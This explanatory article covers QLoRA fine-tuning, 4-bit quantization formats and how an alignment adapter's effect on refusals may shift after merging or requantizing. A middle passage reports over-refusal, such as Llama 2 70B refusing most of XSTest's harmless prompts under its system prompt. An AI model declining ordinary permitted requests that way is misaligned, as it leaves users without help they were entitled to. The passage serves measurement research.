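# QLoRA alignment training and how behaviour shifts after merging or requantization

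## Adapters, 4-bit weights and aligned behaviour

QLoRA is a method for fine-tuning a large language model with far less memory than ordinary training takes. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers called weights. QLoRA rounds the weights to 4 bits each, holds them fixed, and trains a small set of additional numbers called an adapter. The name combines quantization (the rounding) with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, an earlier way of building adapters. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues used the method in *QLoRA* (2023) to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB graphics card.

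Developers use QLoRA, among other things, to shape what a model helps with and what it refuses. Afterwards, someone often merges the adapter into a full set of 16-bit weights, and may then quantize the result again so that the model fits on a laptop. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, and that people usually check these copies only for capability. So the weights that users run may differ from the ones the developer tested.

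### Teaching a model to help and to refuse

A pretrained language model may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer, because it was trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Alignment training turns it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward.

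Models learn to refuse harmful requests by training on example refusals and on comparisons that rank a refusal above a compliant reply. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common later method, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Any of these stages can update an adapter instead of the full weights.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and it depends on what counts as declining. The simplest method is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this wrongly counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Many researchers now have a second language model read the request and the reply and label the result. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, used both methods on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and flagged every model for which they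 differed by 20 points or more.

The choice of judge model also affects the results. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, and it agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Agreement between a judge and a person can be lower. Kaya hand-labelled 800 replies from three small models, in a test that forced each reply to begin with compliant words, and found 78% to 90% agreement with the judge, depending on the model. For one model, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, while Kaya found it in 38.3%. Many of the disputed replies opened like a refusal and hit the 128-token limit around the point where they started to comply. The judge counted a reply only if the harmful content actually appeared, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Both rules are defensible, but the choice between them can nearly double the measured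 rate.

Kaya also measures compliance rather than refusal. The two rates do not always add up to 100%, because a badly damaged model can produce text that neither answers nor declines.

The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They sorted replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which covers replies that refuse and then answer anyway. Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. The weights were identical in both runs, so comparing two sets of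 weights means little unless the system prompt and all other conditions stay the same.

Neither rate is very informative alone. Röttger and colleagues note that a model that refuses every prompt is harmless but useless. By contrast, the unmoderated Mistral 7B model they tested answered almost all the safe prompts but also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model in the test.

Two more measures help compare a model with an altered copy. The shift is the net change in a rate, and churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. Suppose that of 200 harmful prompts, 12 go from refusal to compliance and 10 go from compliance to refusal. The refusal rate falls by one percentage point, and churn is 11%. Someone who reads only the 12 new failures will overestimate how much worse the copy is.

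Alignment training can also make a model worse at other things, and the usual name for that loss is the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT fall below GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense sentence completion, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning removed much of the loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the tax as a formula:

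tax = benchmark score before alignment − benchmark score after alignment

Under this definition, the tax is negative when alignment training improves the score. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same subtraction to models trained to reason at length, but calls the result a "safety tax" and counts only drops. It also starts from the reasoning model just before safety training, rather than the raw pretrained model. Either subtraction isolates the effect of alignment only if nothing else changed between the two models.

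The minimum size of the alignment tax is not fully settled. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites safety-tuning studies in which adding a small amount of safety data improved refusal with little loss on standard benchmarks. Heavier or badly calibrated tuning led to over-refusal.

### LoRA: a thin update to a large matrix

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It is expensive mainly because the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each number it trains, on top of the number itself and its gradient. LoRA avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and learn a separate update D, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were

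W + D, where D = sBA.

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scale factor, normally a constant alpha divided by the rank r. The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so D is initially zero and does not change the model's output.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a mid-sized model, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so each holds 65,536 numbers and together they hold 131,072. That is one trainable number for every 128 weights, or about 0.8%. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as r(n_in + n_out), compared with n_in × n_out for the full matrix.

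Hu and colleagues cut training memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank-4 adapters on only two of the matrices in each attention layer, they also cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

Even with a small adapter, D changes nearly every weight. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, and after training practically every entry is non-zero. D is small in that it takes few numbers to describe and usually changes each weight only slightly.

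Serving software can keep D separate and compute its contribution each time the model runs. Merging instead adds D to a set of base weights once, stores the sum and discards the adapter. A merged model needs no extra computation at run time, and it is one ordinary file that any serving program can load. A separate adapter slows the model by an amount that varies with the set-up. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a single measurement in which reading the prompt took 5.6% longer and generating the reply took 24% longer.

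### Rounding weights in blocks

A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible bit patterns, while a 4-bit number has 16. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value the smaller format can store, and almost every scheme does this block by block.

The quantizer takes a block of weights and uses the largest magnitude in it as the block's scale. It divides every weight by the scale, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1, and rounds each result to the nearest allowed value. It then stores a 4-bit code for each rounded value, along with the block's scale. When the model needs the weights, the software looks up the value for each code and multiplies it by the scale.

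Here is a block of four weights: 0.012, −0.031, 0.050 and −0.004. The scale is 0.050. For simplicity, the allowed values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/7, which uses fifteen of the sixteen codes.

| Weight | Divided by scale | Times 7 | Code | Written back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.24 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.0143 | +0.0023 |
| −0.031 | −0.62 | −4.34 | −4 | −0.0286 | +0.0024 |
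| 0.050 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.0500 | 0 |
| −0.004 | −0.08 | −0.56 | −1 | −0.0071 | −0.0031 |

The first column shows a few of the base weights, W. The fifth shows the dequantized base, W4, which contains only rounded values even if it is stored in a 16-bit file. The last column shows the rounding error, E = W4 − W. The storable values form a grid whose step, the gap between neighbouring values, is 0.050/7 here, or about 0.0071. No error exceeds half a step.

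Applying the same procedure again to the weights in the fifth column leaves them unchanged, because they already lie on the grid. W4 is an on-grid base for this format. W is an off-grid base, because most of its weights fall between grid values.

Blocks have to be small because an outlier increases the step size for every weight in its block. If the 0.050 in the example were 0.50, the step would grow tenfold, to 0.071, and the other three weights would all round to zero. Smaller blocks limit how many weights an outlier affects, but they require storing more scales.

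### NF4 and QLoRA

Evenly spaced values are a poor fit for trained networks, whose weights cluster around zero. Dettmers and colleagues tested the weights feeding each neuron in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found that most sets were consistent with a normal distribution; 7.5% failed the test, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They therefore built 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4, whose sixteen values are quantiles of a normal distribution rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Using quantiles means that each value should receive about the same number of weights. Seven of the values are negative, eight are positive, and one is exactly zero.

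NF4's values are about 0.08 to 0.09 apart near zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends. With NF4, the same four weights become 0.0123, −0.0348, 0.0500 and −0.0046. The two small weights are now much closer to their original values than before, while −0.031 is further off. This trade-off suits a bell-shaped set of weights, since most are small relative to the largest in their block.

QLoRA stores weights in NF4, in blocks of 64. With a 32-bit scale for each block, the scales add 32/64 = 0.5 bits to the 4 bits per weight. Double quantization reduces this overhead by storing the scales as 8-bit numbers in groups of 256, with one 32-bit scale for each group. The overhead drops to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. The 4096 by 4096 matrix from before takes 33.6 MB in 16 bits and about 8.7 MB in NF4 with double quantization, and its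 rank-16 adapter adds 0.26 MB.

Each time a layer runs, the software converts the 4-bit codes for W4 back into 16-bit numbers and does all the multiplication in 16 bits. It multiplies the input by W4 and by the adapter separately, then adds the two results. During training, the gradients pass through W4 to reach A and B, but only A and B change. The original W is not used after rounding, so the adapter learns to work with W4, including its rounding errors.

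QLoRA reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB for full fine-tuning to under 48 GB. Dettmers and colleagues report that its benchmark accuracy matched that of 16-bit fine-tuning. The saving is smaller when compared with LoRA on a 16-bit base. In PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama2 with QLoRA*, a tutorial for the torchtune library, peak memory for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 15.57 GB to 9.29 GB. Torchtune quantizes only the matrices that have an adapter, so the saving depends on how many have one.

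### Other ways to reach 4 bits

NF4 is common in training, but people mostly use other schemes for deployment. A format determines which values a file can store, while a method determines which of those values each weight gets. For instance, Kaya used three methods to make 4-bit copies in the same format, at 4.5 bits per weight.

The methods that recur are these:

- Round-to-nearest gives each weight the closest grid value and ignores everything else, as in the worked example.
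- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds a matrix column by column and after each column adjusts the weights still to come, so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible.
- AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, finds the input channels that carry the largest signals on sample text, scales up their weights before rounding, and scales the inputs down to match, which shrinks the relative error where it matters most.

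GPTQ and AWQ both need sample text for calibration, so the choice of text has some influence on which weights stay accurate. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit to its sample, and that AWQ is less likely to because it uses only the sample's average activation magnitudes.

And the formats:

- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Its 4-bit "K" type groups weights into super-blocks of 256 and, as the *k quants* source header defines the family, stores each weight as a·q + b, a scale times a code plus an offset. Modular's *block_Q4_K* documentation lists the contents of a super-block: 4-bit codes, 6-bit scales and minimums for the smaller groups inside, and a 16-bit scale and minimum for the whole. Q4_K_M is a widely used recipe built on this type.
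- MXFP4 stores each weight as one of ±0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, in blocks of 32. The block's scale has to be a power of two.
- NVFP4 uses the same values in blocks of 16 with a finer 8-bit scale, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

Some developers now release models directly in MXFP4 and NVFP4, which Li and colleagues call microscaling formats, so a 16-bit original may not be publicly available.

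### What one QLoRA run can turn into

When training ends, the developer has an adapter D and a 4-bit base, and what they do with them depends on tooling and convenience. Leaving D beside the 4-bit base reproduces the training set-up. Hu and colleagues merge D into the original weights, as people used to LoRA would naturally do. PyTorch's torchtune converts the NF4 base back to 16 or 32 bits when it saves a checkpoint, and D can be merged into that. For a model that has to end up in 4 bits again, Li and colleagues describe dequantizing the base, adding D and requantizing the result. The options are as follows, where Q(·) is the rounding step.

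| Deployed model | Weights | How someone gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter beside the 4-bit base | W4 and D, stored separately | Load both and add their outputs at every layer |
| Merge into the original base | W + D | Fetch the 16-bit original and add D |
| Merge into the dequantized base | W4 + D | Write the 4-bit base out in 16 bits and add D |
| Requantized merge, dequantized base | Q(W4 + D) | Round the merged W4 + D to 4 bits |
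| Requantized merge, original base | Q(W + D) | Round the merged W + D to 4 bits |

Every row uses the same D, but the resulting models differ. The last two rows each represent many models, because Q can be any of the methods above, with any of the formats as output and any of several tools to run it. A build is one particular combination of method, format and tool.

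## What an adapter learns on a 4-bit base

QLoRA training starts from the rounded model, so the adapter learns a change to the 4-bit weights W4 rather than to the original weights W. Part of that change produces the behaviour the developer wanted. Another part can correct for rounding errors, and the training procedure doesn't separate the two.

### One training step

Take a single layer with input x. Once the software has dequantized the base, the layer's output is

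y = W4·x + sB(A·x).

At rank 16, A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those back to 4,096. The network's last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens in the training reply.

The backward pass works out how a small change in each trainable number would change the loss. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then for one token:

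- the gradient for B is s·g(Ax)ᵀ
- the gradient for A is s·Bᵀg·xᵀ
- the gradient passed down to the previous layer is (W4 + D)ᵀg

W4 stays frozen, but it appears in the third expression, so the software has to dequantize it again during the backward pass, and rounding errors in one layer affect the gradients for every adapter in earlier layers. At the first step, B = 0 makes the gradient for A zero as well, so only B changes.

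The loss therefore depends on W4 + D, not on W + D or any later rounding. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) point out in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* that standard LoRA training never computes its loss on the rounded weights that eventually ship.

### Behaviour and repair

Since W4 = W + E, the trained model can also be written as

W4 + D = W + (E + D).

The total change from the original model is E + D, where E is the quantization error and D is the adapter's update. Training can lower the loss by adding something useful or by cancelling something harmful in E.

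The block of four weights from the worked example shows both. Rounding moved the weight 0.012 up to 0.0143. Suppose the new behaviour works best with 0.0150. An adapter on the 16-bit base would have to add 0.0030, but an adapter on the 4-bit base only has to add 0.0007 because rounding already moved the weight most of the way. Rounding also moved −0.031 to −0.0286. If the new behaviour needs no change there, the ideal D is −0.0024, which only corrects the rounding error. That correction is meant for W4, so adding D to W instead applies it to weights that have no rounding error.

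Other researchers describe the same split. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of LoRA methods, explains that QLoRA's updates both account for quantization error and adapt to the data. *OneComp* (2026), which presents a compression toolkit, lists adaptation and error recovery as separate purposes of the same adapter, and notes that error recovery applies even when the training data look just like the pretraining data.

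### How much of the error a thin matrix can cancel

The toy example sets each weight separately, which a low-rank D cannot do. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, with a strength called its singular value. A rank-16 adapter can cancel at most 16 of the pieces that make up the quantization error, so how much it can repair depends on how quickly the singular values fall off.

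The singular values of rounding error fall off slowly. The error in a weight depends on where that weight lands between two grid values, which has little to do with where its neighbours land. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) models quantization error in embeddings and gradients as random, with an average of zero and a variance proportional to the square of the step size. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix of independent random numbers, the 16 largest singular values account for only about 1.5% of the energy (the sum of the squared entries). Real rounding error is somewhat more structured, but *LQER* (2024) found that its singular values still decay slowly in most layers.

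LoftQ, a method from Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoftQ*, puts this to the test by spending the whole adapter on repair before training starts. It looks for a 4-bit base and an adapter that together come as close as possible to the original weights:

minimize ‖W − W4 − D‖ over W4 and D.

It alternates between two steps. First it subtracts the current D from W and rounds the remainder to get W4. Then it decomposes the error W − W4 and puts the r strongest components into A and B. The first round gives the same base as QLoRA, plus a correction. Further rounds adjust the base and the adapter to each other. Ordinary fine-tuning then starts from this D instead of zero.

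At 4 bits, an adapter can repair only a small part of the quantization error. *Breaking the Blocks* (2026) applied five rounds of LoftQ at rank 16 and measured the sum of the singular values of the remaining error. With blocks of 128, this sum fell by 3.0% in Llama 3 8B and 4.0% in Qwen3 4B. At 2 bits, where the error is much larger, it fell by 10.5% in Llama 3 8B. A higher rank helps. *PiSSA* (2024) measured reductions of 14.6% for LLaMA-2 7B and 18.1% for LLaMA-3 8B at rank 128, so even an adapter of that rank used only for repair leaves more than 80% of the error. Both papers promote methods that compete with LoftQ, but their figures are roughly what one would expect if E is close to noise.

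Weight error can do less damage than its size suggests, because a wrong weight has little effect if its input is nearly always close to zero. *ASER* (2024) multiplied the weight error of layers in a LLaMA-3 8B block by the inputs those layers receive, and found that the product was closer to low-rank than the raw error, with a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones. The effect was stronger in the attention layers than in the feed-forward layers.

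In *QERA*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2024) derived the best low-rank correction for a layer's output. Their method weights the rounding error by the statistics of the layer's inputs before decomposing it. They tested it with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Rounding Llama 3.1 8B to 4.25 bits per weight raised its perplexity from 7.55 to 8.78. A rank-32 correction chosen to reduce the weight error gave 8.83, slightly worse than no correction. One of the same rank chosen to reduce the output error gave 8.33, which removes over a third of the increase caused by rounding.

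An adapter's gradients come from the model's output, so it should behave more like the second correction than the first. But it can only learn repairs that reduce the loss on the training text. If that text contains few harmful requests, an error that shows up mainly on harmful requests adds little to the loss, and training may not correct it.

### Does a better starting point help?

Li, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and reported that they never saw LoftQ do worse than QLoRA overall. Zhang and colleagues later reran the comparison, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

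| Experiment | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA, 4 bits | LoftQ, 4 bits | QLoRA, about 2 bits | LoftQ, about 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yu and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B | 36.9 | 35.1 | 35.0 | did not converge | 20.9 |
| Li, Yu and colleagues, LLaMA-2 13B | 43.1 | 39.9 | 45.0 | did not converge | 25.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B | 39.4 | 30.7 | 28.6 | 12.8 | 18.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 5.1 | 13.7 |

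LoftQ clearly helps at around 2 bits. QLoRA fails outright at that precision in some set-ups, but *LowRA* (2025) used it to train LLaMA-2 at 2 bits, with much worse results than at 4 bits.

At 4 bits, LoftQ's results are mixed. Its one large gain, on the 13B model, even puts it ahead of 16-bit LoRA. Li, Yu and colleagues suspect that the 16-bit run overfitted, and adding weight decay (a penalty on large adapter values) did raise its score to 45.3. On WikiText-2, the 7B model's perplexity was 5.24 with LoftQ, compared with 5.70 with QLoRA and 5.08 with 16-bit LoRA. In *Breaking the Blocks*, LoftQ beat QLoRA on commonsense questions by 5.4 points with Llama 3 8B and by about 2 points with two Qwen3 models. Removing a few per cent of the weight error seems unlikely to explain a 5-point gain. LoftQ also starts both A and B away from zero, which changes the early course of training and may explain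 some of the gain.

*QuAILoRA* (Lawton, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2024) chooses the adapter's starting values to reduce quantization error. On average, this gave a 4-bit run 86% of the accuracy gain it would have got from using an 8-bit base. A standard QLoRA run, whose adapter starts from zero, therefore appears to leave some repairable quantization damage in place.

### Fine-tuning on 4 bits and on 16 bits

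The best-known evidence that 4-bit training doesn't reduce accuracy comes from 2023, when Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters on LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, using two instruction datasets, Alpaca and FLAN v2. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with five solved examples in each prompt. Mean accuracy was 53.0% on the 16-bit base and 53.1% on NF4 with double quantization, although the eight NF4 scores in their table average 53.0%. An ordinary 4-bit floating-point format averaged 52.2%.

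The averages match, but the individual pairs differ. With FLAN v2, the 33B model scored 1.3 points lower on an NF4 base than on a 16-bit one, and the 65B model scored 1.4 points higher. There is no obvious reason for rounding to help one model and hurt the other, so much of this is probably variation between runs. The experiment could not have detected a half-point difference in any one model.

Later comparisons mostly find small gaps, with exceptions:

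- *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to label the intent and details of user requests. Exact-match accuracy started at or near zero and reached 57.9%, 63.1% and 66.2% with 16-bit fine-tuning. QLoRA, with its adapter kept in 16 bits, reached 57.2%, 63.4% and 65.2%.
- Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 models on maths problems with reinforcement learning. At 4 billion parameters, full precision and 4-bit QLoRA earned nearly the same average reward on the test problems (0.555 and 0.554). QLoRA was behind at 8 billion (0.556 against 0.594) and further behind at 0.6 billion (0.240 against 0.307).
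- Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA-2 7B result on GSM8K, in the table above, is the outlier: QLoRA trailed 16-bit LoRA by 8.7 points. Li, Yu and colleagues found a gap of 1.8 points for the same model and benchmark.

The gaps Kumar and colleagues report are difficult to attribute to precision. The researchers describe the 16-bit runs only as full-precision training, not as LoRA, and the QLoRA runs used a learning rate a hundred times higher. The adapter, the learning rate and the precision may all have contributed.

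Preference training on a quantized base is fairly common, but the published examples provide little evidence about refusal. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) uses DPO with LoRA and QLoRA to classify mental-health text. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) uses DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to answer questions about AI policy, with the frozen base in 8 bits rather than 4.

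DPO may repair less of the quantization error than supervised training does. The DPO loss falls when the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen reference model does. With adapters, that reference is usually the same quantized base with the adapter switched off. A repair that makes both replies more likely by the same factor would lower a supervised loss but leave the DPO loss unchanged. This follows from the formula, and no experiment appears to have checked it.

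### What parity leaves open about refusal

These results make it unlikely that a 4-bit base prevents an adapter from learning to refuse. The small models in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* learned a task they could not do at all before, and they learned it about as well on a 4-bit base as on a 16-bit one.

Matching MMLU averages don't show that a QLoRA-trained model refuses the same requests as a LoRA-trained one. MMLU asks for one of four letters, so it barely tests refusal. Two models can also have the same average while answering different questions correctly, and for refusal it matters which requests a model declines. Dettmers and colleagues found that a strong MMLU score does not imply a strong score on a chatbot benchmark, or the reverse, which suggests that MMLU is also a poor guide to what a chatbot refuses.

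No published study appears to measure how much of D is error correction in an alignment run. Comparing D with −E directly would not settle this. If E looks like noise, the cosine similarity would be low whether or not D corrects the error, because even the best possible rank-16 correction reaches only about 0.12 with −E.

A better experiment would train two adapters on the same alignment data, in the same order and from the same starting values: D16 on the original base and D4 on the 4-bit base. The researcher would then run a set of test prompts through the original model, collect the inputs X that reach each layer, and compute

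repair share = −⟨(D4 − D16)X, EX⟩ / ‖EX‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If the two adapters are identical, the share is 0. If D4 equals D16 minus the full rounding error, the share is 1. Random differences between training runs should average out over several seeds. Computing the share separately for harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary text would show whether the repairs reach the prompts on which refusal depends.

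Measuring refusal rates for W + D16, W4 + D16 and W4 + D4 would complete the test. The gap between the first two shows how rounding affects refusal when the adapter was not trained to compensate for it. If W4 + D4 closes that gap, part of the model's refusal behaviour depends on the adapter's corrections for rounding. The experiment would need only a handful of ordinary fine-tuning runs for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

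## Merging into the original 16-bit weights or the dequantized ones

A developer who wants a standalone 16-bit model can add the adapter, D, to either the dequantized weights or the original ones. The first option gives W4 + D, the model that came out of training. The second gives W + D, which may be better but which nobody has trained or tested. The two files have the same size and format and load in the same software, so it is hard for a user to tell which one they have.

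### How far apart the two merges are

For an input x, one merged layer computes (W4 + D)x and the other computes (W + D)x. Since W4 = W + E, the difference is

(W4 + D)x − (W + D)x = Ex.

D cancels out, so for a given input the gap in one layer doesn't depend on what the adapter learned. Every quantized layer has such a gap, even one without an adapter, but layers that stayed in 16 bits have none.

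The gap also carries forward, because a change in one layer's output changes the next layer's input. Let x now be the input that a later layer receives in the trained model, and x + δ the input it receives in W + D. Its output then differs from the trained model's by

(W + D)(x + δ) − (W4 + D)x = (W + D)δ − Ex.

The first term passes on the change from earlier layers, and the second adds the layer's own.

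In the earlier four-weight example, the new behaviour requires changing the weight 0.012 to 0.0150 and leaving the other three as they were. On the 4-bit base, the adapter has learned the right updates for the first two weights but hasn't corrected the rounding error in the fourth.

| W | E | D | Intended weight | W4 + D | W + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | +0.0023 | +0.0007 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0127 |
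| −0.031 | +0.0024 | −0.0024 | −0.0310 | −0.0310 | −0.0334 |
| 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| −0.004 | −0.0031 | 0 | −0.0040 | −0.0071 | −0.0040 |

Suppose the four weights feed a single output and the input is (1, 1, 1, 0). The original model gives 0.0310, and the target is 0.0340. W4 + D gives exactly 0.0340, but W + D gives 0.0293. Rounding had raised the output to 0.0357, so the adapter learned to lower it by 0.0017. The original model's output was already below the target, so the same reduction moves it further away.

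The result reverses for the input (0, 0, 1, 1). W + D matches the intended output of 0.0460, while W4 + D gives 0.0429 because the error in the fourth weight is uncorrected. So neither merge is better for every input, even in this tiny layer.

If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution, NF4 quantization in blocks of 64 makes a typical error of about 9% of a typical weight. Adapter updates can be as small as these errors. Li and colleagues found, in a different 4-bit format, that nearly all the updates they measured were smaller than half the gap between adjacent storable values, which is also about the largest error that rounding can make. Switching bases can therefore change individual weights as much as fine-tuning did. Behaviour may change much less, because the effects of the entries of the adapter update D add up on inputs like the training data, while those of the quantization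 error E mostly cancel when a layer sums thousands of products.

Even W4 + D matches the trained model only up to the rounding from storing the sum in 16 bits. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user merged an adapter into a 16-bit base and compared the 4,096 numbers the model produced for one text before and after merging. The root-mean-square difference was 0.0458, and about 10% of the numbers were identical. The user had loaded the base in 16 bits, so E presumably did not contribute to the difference. It is hard to tell whether 0.0458 is large without knowing the typical size of the numbers. A reply described some loss of precision as inevitable.

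### The case for the original weights

The main argument for W + D is that W is a better base. Zhang and colleagues' perplexity figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how much quantization can degrade a model before any fine-tuning. Training on the 4-bit base recovers some of that loss before the merge, so the benefit of merging into W is smaller than the full loss.

The gain from merging an adapter into the original weights depends on the model family. Lawton and colleagues compared QLoRA on 4-bit and 8-bit bases and found little difference in perplexity after fine-tuning for LLaMA models, but a larger difference for the other families they tested. A developer merging a LLaMA adapter into the original weights therefore has relatively little to gain. Even this comparison favours W + D, because each adapter ran on the base it was trained on, whereas W + D moves the adapter to a different base.

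*Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) shows that an adapter can be trained on one base and deployed on another. Its method, LoRAM, prunes a model, trains an adapter on the smaller model, and then applies the adapter to the full one. But LoRAM includes a recovery step, which uses a record of the removed parts to fit the adapter to the full model. Ordinary merging has no equivalent step for rounding errors.

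The case for W4 + D is simpler because the results of any safety test on the trained model apply to it almost unchanged. W + D needs its own tests, which a developer can run. It also requires access to W, which isn't public for models released only in a 4-bit format.

### When the original weights backfire

W + D goes wrong when D contains corrections for errors that W doesn't have. As before, D16 is the adapter trained on the original base, and D4 is the adapter trained on the 4-bit base with the same data, so W + D16 is the result of ordinary 16-bit LoRA. The difference R = D4 − D16 is everything the adapter learned differently because of rounding.

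Measured against W + D16,

- W4 + D4 is off by E + R
- W + D4 is off by R alone.

For a set of layer inputs X, expanding the squares gives

‖(E + R)X‖² − ‖RX‖² = ‖EX‖² × (1 − 2 × repair share),

where the repair share, −⟨RX, EX⟩ / ‖EX‖², is the quantity defined in the previous section. If the adapter has repaired less than half of the rounding damage, W + D4 is closer to the 16-bit LoRA result. If it has repaired more than half, W4 + D4 is closer. The two inputs in the worked example are the extremes, with repair shares of 1 and 0.

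For an ordinary 4-bit run, the share is probably below one half, since even Zhang and colleagues' best rank-32 correction undid only a little over a third of the increase in perplexity. W + D would then be the closer of the two to 16-bit LoRA, at least on general text and one layer at a time. The share could be much higher on prompts that resemble the alignment data, because training reduces the loss on those prompts.

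Dettmers and colleagues concluded that adapter fine-tuning can fully recover the performance lost to quantization. This doesn't imply a repair share near 1, because an adapter can reach the same benchmark score by learning the task in a way that suits W4, without restoring what the original layers computed.

A high repair share is more likely with a higher rank, which allows more correction, and with 2-bit rounding, which creates larger errors for training to correct. LoftQ is the clearest case because it puts a correction into the adapter before training begins. Adding that adapter to W itself applies the correction to weights that have no rounding error, so the merged model would differ from the original even without any training.

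Indirect evidence suggests that adapters fit the precision they train on. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) compares adapters trained for each quantization setting, from 2.5 to 4 bits, with one adapter shared across all of them. The shared adapter was much less accurate on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. The test used RoBERTa-Large, a text-classification model far smaller than current chat models. It also included settings below 4 bits, where rounding errors are much larger, and didn't involve moving an adapter to a 16-bit base. The result supports the idea that D depends on its base, but not any particular estimate of what W + D loses.

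### Where the advice to dequantize first comes from

Practitioners often recommend dequantizing the base before merging. Much of this advice goes back to the documentation of TRL, Hugging Face's library for alignment training. In version 0.7.10, the *DPO Trainer* page credits Tim Dettmers, the lead author of QLoRA, with the suggestion to quantize the base, merge the adapter and convert the result back to 16 bits. The page attributes "1-2% reduced performance" and more empty responses to merging into an unquantized base, but gives no model, benchmark or experiment for either claim.

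By version 0.9.4, the advice on Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page had changed. The page credits Benjamin Marie, who writes about fine-tuning language models, with the recommendation to dequantize the base model before merging, and it no longer gives the 1–2% figure. The order matters because merging directly into 4-bit layers rounds the merged weights to 4 bits, and converting them to 16 bits afterwards doesn't undo that rounding.

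People who merge adapters also cite Marie's perplexity figures, but the most quoted pair doesn't show whether W4 + D is better than W + D. In the comments on a merging script by the GitHub user ChrisHayduk, one person reports that Marie measured a perplexity of 3.7411 for a merged model in 16 bits and 5.2509 after loading the same model in 4 bits. The folder name in the code suggests that the model was a dequantized merge. If so, the figures compare W4 + D with Q(W4 + D) and show that quantizing the merged model again did serious damage.

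ChrisHayduk's script, which combines code from two other GitHub users, carries out the dequantized merge in four steps:

1. It loads the base in NF4.
2. It replaces each 4-bit layer with an ordinary 16-bit layer holding the dequantized values.
3. It attaches the adapter.
4. It merges the adapter and saves the result.

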